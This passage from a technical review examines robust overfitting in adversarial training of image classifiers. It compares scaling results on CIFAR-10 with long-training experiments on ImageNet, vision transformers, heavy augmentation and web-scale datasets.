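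$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\left(\frac{B}{D}+(Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta}+E'$$

Here $E'$ again depends on the FID, and the constants are refitted. Once $B/D$ is smaller than the quality term, more images hardly help. With the published constants, the two terms are equal at about 300,000 images for an FID of 35.54 and at about 1.3 billion for an FID of 1.65. Bartoldson and colleagues describe this as overfitting sooner on worse data. The predicted loss levels off as $D$ grows and never rises, so this is not robust overfitting.

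### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

To find out why the predicted ceiling is about 90% rather than 100% even with perfect data, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. They judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning the picture no longer clearly showed its labelled class. Some were ambiguous and others looked like a different animal or vehicle. If people had classified all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy would have been 90.46%.

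The close match with the formula may be partly luck. The three people were members of the research team, and the attack was aimed at the network rather than at them. But perturbations of 8/255 made the labels wrong for about 7% of the test set, which weakens one reason to doubt the label-noise explanation of robust overfitting, namely that people usually can't see perturbations of that size. Bartoldson and colleagues also show an image of a horse that the weaker 10-step attack used in training had turned into something between a horse and a dog. That is one example, and attacks on less robust networks may change the visible content less often, so the share of wrong labels in ordinary adversarial training is still unknown.

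### What more compute buys

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that more computation improved robustness only slightly. They trained 320 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, and the best AutoAttack accuracy for a given amount of computation was proportional to that amount raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise a network's accuracy from 60% to 61.4%.

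The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues gives a gain of about 3 points for ten times the computation used in the first row of the table above, if the increase is split nearly equally between a larger network and more images. The difference is probably due mainly to the data. Debenedetti and colleagues used either no generated images or the same million, so their extra computation went into larger networks, more attack steps and more passes over the same images. Their returns were better with the generated images than without. Their training code also fell short of published results, reaching 59.92% with a setup for which an earlier paper had reported 63.58%. That shortfall is larger than either estimate of the gain from ten times the computation.

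Neither study suggests that scaling up would solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their largest run used.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that robust learning can need vastly more data than ordinary learning. In their example, an input has many large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. The tiny feature reveals the label, so an ordinary classifier learns the task easily, but an attacker can erase that feature. A robust classifier has to use the large features, and an arbitrary rule sets the label separately for each combination of them. Sixteen large features have 65,536 combinations, so a learner with 1,000 training examples can only guess the labels of nearly all of them. Image classes are much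 more regular, but Prach and Lampert found that the amount of training data was also the main factor in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using networks designed to guarantee that small ℓ2 changes to the input have a limited effect on the output.

### Records since 2024

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues got their best result, 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a WRN-94-16 that has 366 million weights. They trained it on 500 million examples drawn from 300 million different generated images and the CIFAR-10 training set, so they used some images more than once. One example in eight was an original CIFAR-10 image, which means they trained on each original about 1,250 times.

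*MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024) then raised the record on RobustBench, the main leaderboard, to 75.28% with the same WRN-94-16 design. *VanillaBench* (July 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, counts 98 models on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the newest of which dates from 2024. Stronger networks may exist that nobody has submitted. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still presents the 2024 findings, including the plateau near 90%, as the scaling trend for CIFAR-10.

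Papers now rarely report the gap between best and final accuracy. RobustBench records a single AutoAttack accuracy for each model, Debenedetti and colleagues stopped their runs early, and Bartoldson and colleagues don't report best and final accuracies separately. The evidence that added data remove the decline therefore still comes mainly from the 2023 measurements by Wang, Pang and colleagues, for one network on CIFAR-10.

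## Adversarial training on ImageNet

Two papers seem to disagree about the effect of long adversarial training on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images, roughly 25 times as many as CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues continued training two released ResNet-50 models (50-layer relatives of ResNet-18) and saw robust test error rise by more than 20 percentage points. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lengthened training from 50 to 300 epochs and found that robust accuracy improved in all six networks tested.

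The two results are compatible because Rice and colleagues measured a fall within a single run, while Singh and colleagues compared the best checkpoints of short and long runs. It is less clear whether the decline seen on CIFAR-10 also occurs on ImageNet with a modern training recipe.

### Continued training of two released models

One of the released models was trained against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255, the other against ℓ2 attacks. Rice and colleagues kept the original settings but trained for more epochs at low learning rates. The table compares the results with their CIFAR-10 run, including the share of best robust accuracy lost, which is calculated from their figures.

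| Run | Robust error, best → final (%) | Gap (points) | Share of best robust accuracy lost | Clean error, best → final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 43.2 → 51.4 | 8.2 | 14% | 13.9 → 13.4 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.7 → 85.5 | 22.8 | 61% | 37.0 → 50.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 63.0 → 94.8 | 31.8 | 86% | 40.1 → 63.2 |

The size of the ℓ∞ decline is uncertain. Robust error over the last five epochs had a standard deviation of 8.87 points, compared with 0.41 on CIFAR-10, and the curves were so noisy that Rice and colleagues plotted ten-epoch averages. If error varied that much around a constant level, the lowest error in 50 epochs would be about 20 points below the average by chance alone.

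The released model is a fairer starting point, with 66.4% robust error before any further training. Error rose 19.1 points from there, about twice the difference that fluctuation of this size would typically produce. The smoothed curve also got gradually worse, so the decline in robustness is probably real, but 22.8 points probably overstates it. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the ℓ2 result, since the final error there had a standard deviation of only 1.16 points.

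The ℓ2 budget is unclear. Rice and colleagues give it as 76/255 (about 0.3) in their tables, 128/255 (about 0.5) in the main text and 3 in the appendix. The published conference version has the same ImageNet error rates and the same mismatch between table and text. The appendix value is the most credible, because the attack took seven steps of length 0.5, and a single step would roughly span either of the smaller budgets. Since 765/255 is exactly 3, the 76/255 in the tables may be missing a final 5. An ℓ2 length of 3, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel image, changes each value by about 2 levels, which is similar to the change per value under the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10.

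The models' earlier training matters too. According to its logs, the ℓ2 model had trained for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 and at least 10 more at 0.01. Rice and colleagues continued at 0.01 and saw no significant change until they cut the rate to 0.001 at epoch 150. On CIFAR-10, the first cut, from 0.1 to 0.01, is usually enough to start the decline. Rice and colleagues found no logs for the ℓ∞ model, so its earlier schedule is unknown. Its checkpoint showed that it had trained for at least one epoch at 0.001, and they continued at that rate.

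Rice and colleagues treat these results as the same phenomenon as on CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 decline did follow a learning-rate cut, and both models lost more robustness than clean accuracy. Of the test images that the ℓ∞ model classified correctly without an attack, it still classified about 59% correctly under attack at the best checkpoint and 29% at the end of training. For the ℓ2 model, that share fell from 62% to 14%. If the networks had only become worse classifiers overall, these shares would have stayed roughly constant.

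The large rise in clean error fits less well with the CIFAR-10 results, where clean error usually falls slightly, although smaller rises have occurred elsewhere, such as on CIFAR-100 under ℓ2. Unstable training could explain the rise instead of robust overfitting. It would also account for the fluctuations in the ℓ∞ run, where clean error had a standard deviation of 14.32 points. Error on attacked training images could distinguish the two explanations, because it keeps falling in robust overfitting but would probably rise if training were unstable. Rice and colleagues list only test error for these runs. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that continued training can ruin a robust ImageNet model, but weaker evidence that memorisation is the reason.

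### Longer schedules for six networks

Singh and colleagues trained three kinds of network. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from vision transformers, and ViT-S is a small vision transformer. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S is a hybrid that uses convolutions but, like a transformer, processes the image at one resolution throughout. Each network normally starts by cutting the image into patches in a single step, but Singh and colleagues also tried replacing that step with a few small convolutional layers, called a convolutional stem.

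They trained with a budget of 4/255 and two steps of APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack. The robust accuracies below were measured with AutoAttack at the same budget on 5,000 images.

| Network | Robust accuracy, 50 epochs (%) | Robust accuracy, 300 epochs (%) | Gain (points) | Gain in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.5 | 48.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
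| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 47.5 | 49.5 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 38.5 | 44.2 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 42.1 | 45.9 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| ViT-S | 39.2 | 44.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 44.0 | 48.1 | 4.1 | 2.6 |

Two larger networks with convolutional stems also improved when trained for 250 epochs instead of 50. ConvNeXt-B went from 54.38% to 56.14%, and ViT-B from 52.58% to 54.66%.

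These scores come from the most robust saved checkpoint rather than from the end of training. Singh and colleagues chose it by attacking the saved checkpoints on 4,000 separate validation images. The table would look the same if robust accuracy had peaked at epoch 200 and then dropped five points by epoch 300. The selection process would have produced most of the data for a learning curve, but neither the paper nor its appendices include one.

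In the appendix, Singh and colleagues report switching to a ten-step attack to choose the checkpoint for the medium and large networks, because the one-step attack gave several checkpoints almost identical scores. This is indirect evidence of a plateau near the peak instead of the brief spike often seen on CIFAR-10. We can infer little from it about how the last checkpoint compares with the best one, and a one-step attack can miss a decline that a stronger attack would find.

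Longer schedules also improve the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10 without preventing robust overfitting. The gains on ImageNet are similar in size to those Gowal and colleagues reported, so they don't show that robust overfitting is absent there.

The improvement also depends on the attack. Singh and colleagues tested the same six networks against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes to an image and were not used in training. Four of the networks scored 0.1 to 2.8 points lower after 300 epochs than after 50. Under ℓ2 attacks, also not used in training, the three networks without a convolutional stem changed by at most 0.2 points, while the three with one gained 0.6 to 3.3 points.

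### Counting repetitions

The numbers don't support the idea that ImageNet networks avoid the decline because they see each image fewer times, even though extra images remove the decline on CIFAR-10. The table uses a batch size of 128 for CIFAR-10 and 1,392 for ImageNet, the size that Singh and colleagues used for their small networks.

| Run | Image presentations (millions) | Passes per image | Weight updates |
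|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to a typical peak at epoch 110 | 5.5 | 110 | 43,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 200 epochs | 10 | 200 | 78,000 |
| ImageNet, 50 epochs | 64 | 50 | 46,000 |
| ImageNet, 300 epochs | 384 | 300 | 276,000 |

A 300-epoch run on ImageNet involves 38 times as many image presentations as a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, but the dataset is also about 26 times as large, so each image is shown 300 times rather than 200. By either measure, the ImageNet run continues well past the point where a typical CIFAR-10 run peaks, so if its robust accuracy really doesn't decline, the reason can't be that it repeats each image fewer times.

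The true number of repetitions is even higher, because Singh and colleagues started from networks already trained on clean ImageNet images. They trained the small networks with a convolutional stem for another 100 epochs on clean images, in addition to the training most of the weights had already received.

Singh and colleagues measure training compute by counting every forward and backward pass through the network, including those that compute the attack. Training for 300 epochs with a two-step attack takes 900 passes per image, while 200 epochs with the ten-step attack common on CIFAR-10 takes 2,200. But attack steps don't change the weights, so the extra passes on CIFAR-10 make the attack more thorough without giving the network more opportunities to memorise an image.

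Fifty epochs is also a very short baseline, since robust accuracy peaked at roughly 90 epochs in the CIFAR-10 runs with few or no generated images. Comparing 100 and 300 epochs on ImageNet would therefore be more informative than comparing 50 and 300.

### Vision transformers that gained nothing

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, found no benefit from training ViT-B and Swin-B (a transformer that works at several scales) for 80 epochs instead of 40. The longer schedule may even have made the final network less robust. Singh and colleagues present their own gains from longer training as evidence against this finding.

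However, Mo and colleagues ran that comparison on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, rather than on the full ImageNet. They used a budget of 8/255. They don't say which dataset they used for each network, but they probably trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 and Swin-B on Imagenette, since they report results for those pairs in the neighbouring experiment on data augmentation. At ImageNet's average of 1,280 training images per class, ten classes would have about 13,000 images, a quarter as many as CIFAR-10.

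The learning-rate schedule also limits what the experiment can show about robust overfitting. In the 40-epoch run, the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 36 and to 0.001 at epoch 38. In the 80-epoch run, the cuts came at epochs 75 and 78. Both runs ended within about five epochs of the first cut, so nearly all the extra training was at the high learning rate. The result suggests that the networks had little left to gain at that rate, but it doesn't show what longer training at the lower rates would have done.

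Clean pre-training may be part of the reason. Both networks started from weights trained on clean ImageNet images, so they had less to learn than the randomly initialised networks of Gowal and colleagues, which did benefit from longer schedules. But Singh and colleagues also used clean pre-training and still saw gains. The main remaining differences are their much larger dataset, their heavier augmentation and the sixfold increase in training length.

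Elsewhere in the paper, Mo and colleagues trained on the full ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, but for only 10 epochs to save time. Their ordinary ViT-B reached 28.81% accuracy under AutoAttack. Singh and colleagues trained a ViT-B for 50 epochs with a different recipe and reached 50.02%. Neither figure shows whether robust accuracy declined during training.

### Budget, resolution and number of classes

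The usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 standard. Smaller budgets produce a milder decline on CIFAR-10, as Wei and colleagues' curves show, so the smaller budget could make robust overfitting on ImageNet less severe. But budget can't explain why Rice and colleagues saw a collapse while Singh and colleagues saw gains, because both groups trained at 4/255 under ℓ∞.

A direct test would repeat the comparison of 50 and 300 epochs at 8/255. In their closest experiment, Singh and colleagues took networks trained at 4/255 and trained them for 25 more epochs at 8/255. Their ConvNeXt-B reached 33.2% robust accuracy at 8/255, higher than earlier models, but this result doesn't show whether more epochs would have helped or harmed.

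Differences in image resolution make perturbation budgets hard to compare across datasets. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change each one independently. A perturbation at 4/255 can therefore have an ℓ2 length of up to about 6.1, compared with 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. But distances between images also grow with resolution, so a longer perturbation isn't necessarily more damaging.

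Singh and colleagues tested networks trained at 224 by 224 on larger images. Going to 256 by 256 gives an attacker 31% more values to change, yet the robust accuracy of their ConvNeXt-B at 4/255 rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. At 8/255, it also rose slightly at 256 but fell by 2.5 points at 320. Larger images evidently help both the network and the attacker, and which one benefits more depends on the perturbation budget. Singh and colleagues did not train at other resolutions, so the effect of resolution on robust overfitting remains untested.

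More classes do not appear to protect against robust overfitting. Tiny-ImageNet, with 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels, lies between the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet in resolution and number of classes. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* reports clear robust overfitting in a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny-ImageNet. Robust test accuracy rose for 100 epochs, fell from the first learning-rate cut, and rose slightly at the second cut at epoch 150 before levelling off. Meanwhile, training error approached zero and the robust generalization gap grew throughout. The paper reports the same pattern on CIFAR-100.

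ImageNet averages about 1,280 images per class, which is not unusually many. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet have 500, but CIFAR-10, where robust overfitting is well established, has 5,000.

### Augmentation

Singh and colleagues used much heavier data augmentation than the random crops and flips common on CIFAR-10. Besides CutMix, their recipe included:

- MixUp, which blends two training images and their labels;
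- RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions;
- random erasing, which blanks out part of the image.

With this recipe, an image usually appears in a different mixture on each of its 300 passes. ImageNet has about 800 billion possible pairs of training images, so the same mixture will rarely recur in 384 million presentations. Memorising one altered image is therefore of little use for the next, as with generated images on CIFAR-10.

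Mixing images does not by itself keep robust accuracy from falling during training. When Rice and colleagues added MixUp to a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust test error still rose from a low of 46.3% to 49.1% at the end of training. With cutout, which masks a square of the image, it rose from 46.7% to 48.8%. These increases of 2.8 and 2.1 points are well below the 6 to 8 points other groups measured for the same network without these augmentations. The heavier recipe on ImageNet might reduce the gap further, but Singh and colleagues did not measure it.

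They also never lengthened training without heavy augmentation. They first added clean pre-training, then heavy augmentation, and finally increased training from 50 to 300 epochs. The gains in robust accuracy below are in percentage points.

| Network | Clean pre-training | Heavy augmentation | 50 → 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 4.5 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
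| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 7.2 | −0.4 | 5.7 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 8.3 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| ViT-S | 7.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 9.9 | −0.3 | 4.1 |

The two ConvNeXt-T networks benefited from heavy augmentation within 50 epochs and then gained about 2 points from longer training. The other four got almost nothing from augmentation at first, but gained roughly twice as much from the longer schedule. Singh and colleagues explain that heavy augmentation makes the task harder, so these networks need more time to benefit from it. Part of the gain from 300 epochs may therefore come from learning this harder task, which a network trained with only crops and flips would not face.

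Clean pre-training matters here partly because it makes heavy augmentation usable. When Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation, training failed.

The recipe also included label smoothing and weight averaging, which can both reduce overfitting. Label smoothing takes a share of each label's weight, here 10%, and spreads it over all the classes. In 50-epoch runs, changing that share to zero or 20% changed robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Cutting weight decay to a tenth of its usual value lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points, and weight averaging had little or no effect. Such small effects would be expected if the networks were not yet overfitting at 50 epochs. Singh and colleagues did not repeat these tests at 300 epochs, where these measures would matter more if robust accuracy had begun to decline.

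### How closely the networks fit their training images

Robust overfitting may be milder on ImageNet because the networks can't fit so many attacked images closely. A ResNet-18 has about 220 weights per training image on CIFAR-10 and 110 on Tiny-ImageNet, and it overfits on both. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T has about 22 weights per image, and even ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million weights, has about 69 per image.

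The ratio of weights to training images may not predict overfitting well. The ResNet-50 that Rice and colleagues trained has only about 20 weights per ImageNet image, yet its robust accuracy fell further than that of any CIFAR-10 network in the comparison. Either such a fall doesn't require a close fit to the training set, or something other than overfitting caused much of it.

Having many weights also doesn't guarantee that a network will fit its training images closely. Mo and colleagues trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 from random weights, and it reached only about 30% robust accuracy on the training images despite having about 1,700 weights per image. Starting from weights pretrained on clean ImageNet images improved the fit and raised robustness by about 20 points. How closely a network fits depends on its design, starting weights and data augmentation as well as its size.

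Robust accuracy on the training images would therefore be a better guide to robust overfitting than the number of weights. It would ideally be measured without MixUp and CutMix, since blended images are harder to classify. Low training accuracy throughout a 300-epoch run would explain why robust test accuracy did not decline. High training accuracy without a decline would be more surprising, because it would mean that ImageNet networks can fit attacked images closely without losing robust test accuracy as they do on CIFAR-10.

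### Training on web-scale datasets

Larger datasets reduce the number of repetitions much further. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers with up to a billion weights on datasets ranging from ImageNet to DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. Their largest model reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. Model size and data both increased, so the gain can't be credited to the extra data alone.

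To reduce the compute needed for training, Wang, Li and colleagues split it into two stages. The network first trains on 112 by 112 pixel images against a one-step attack, then trains briefly on 224 by 224 pixel images against a three-step attack. On ImageNet, the first stage lasts 200 epochs by default, or 256 million image presentations, and the second lasts 20 epochs.

For a ViT-B, the second stage raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 39.3% to 52.5%, even though it followed a long first stage. The second stage changed both the image size and the attack, so the network was adapting to the test conditions, and the gain is not a direct test of Rice and colleagues' finding that prolonged training reduces robust accuracy. A comparable experiment would continue the first stage unchanged for another 20 epochs. The ImageNet ablations report one score per setting, so how robust accuracy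 changed within each stage is unknown.

The 256 million image presentations in the ImageNet schedule would cover only about a fifth of DataComp-1B once. A run of that length would therefore include almost none of the repeated exposure that seems to drive robust overfitting on CIFAR-10.
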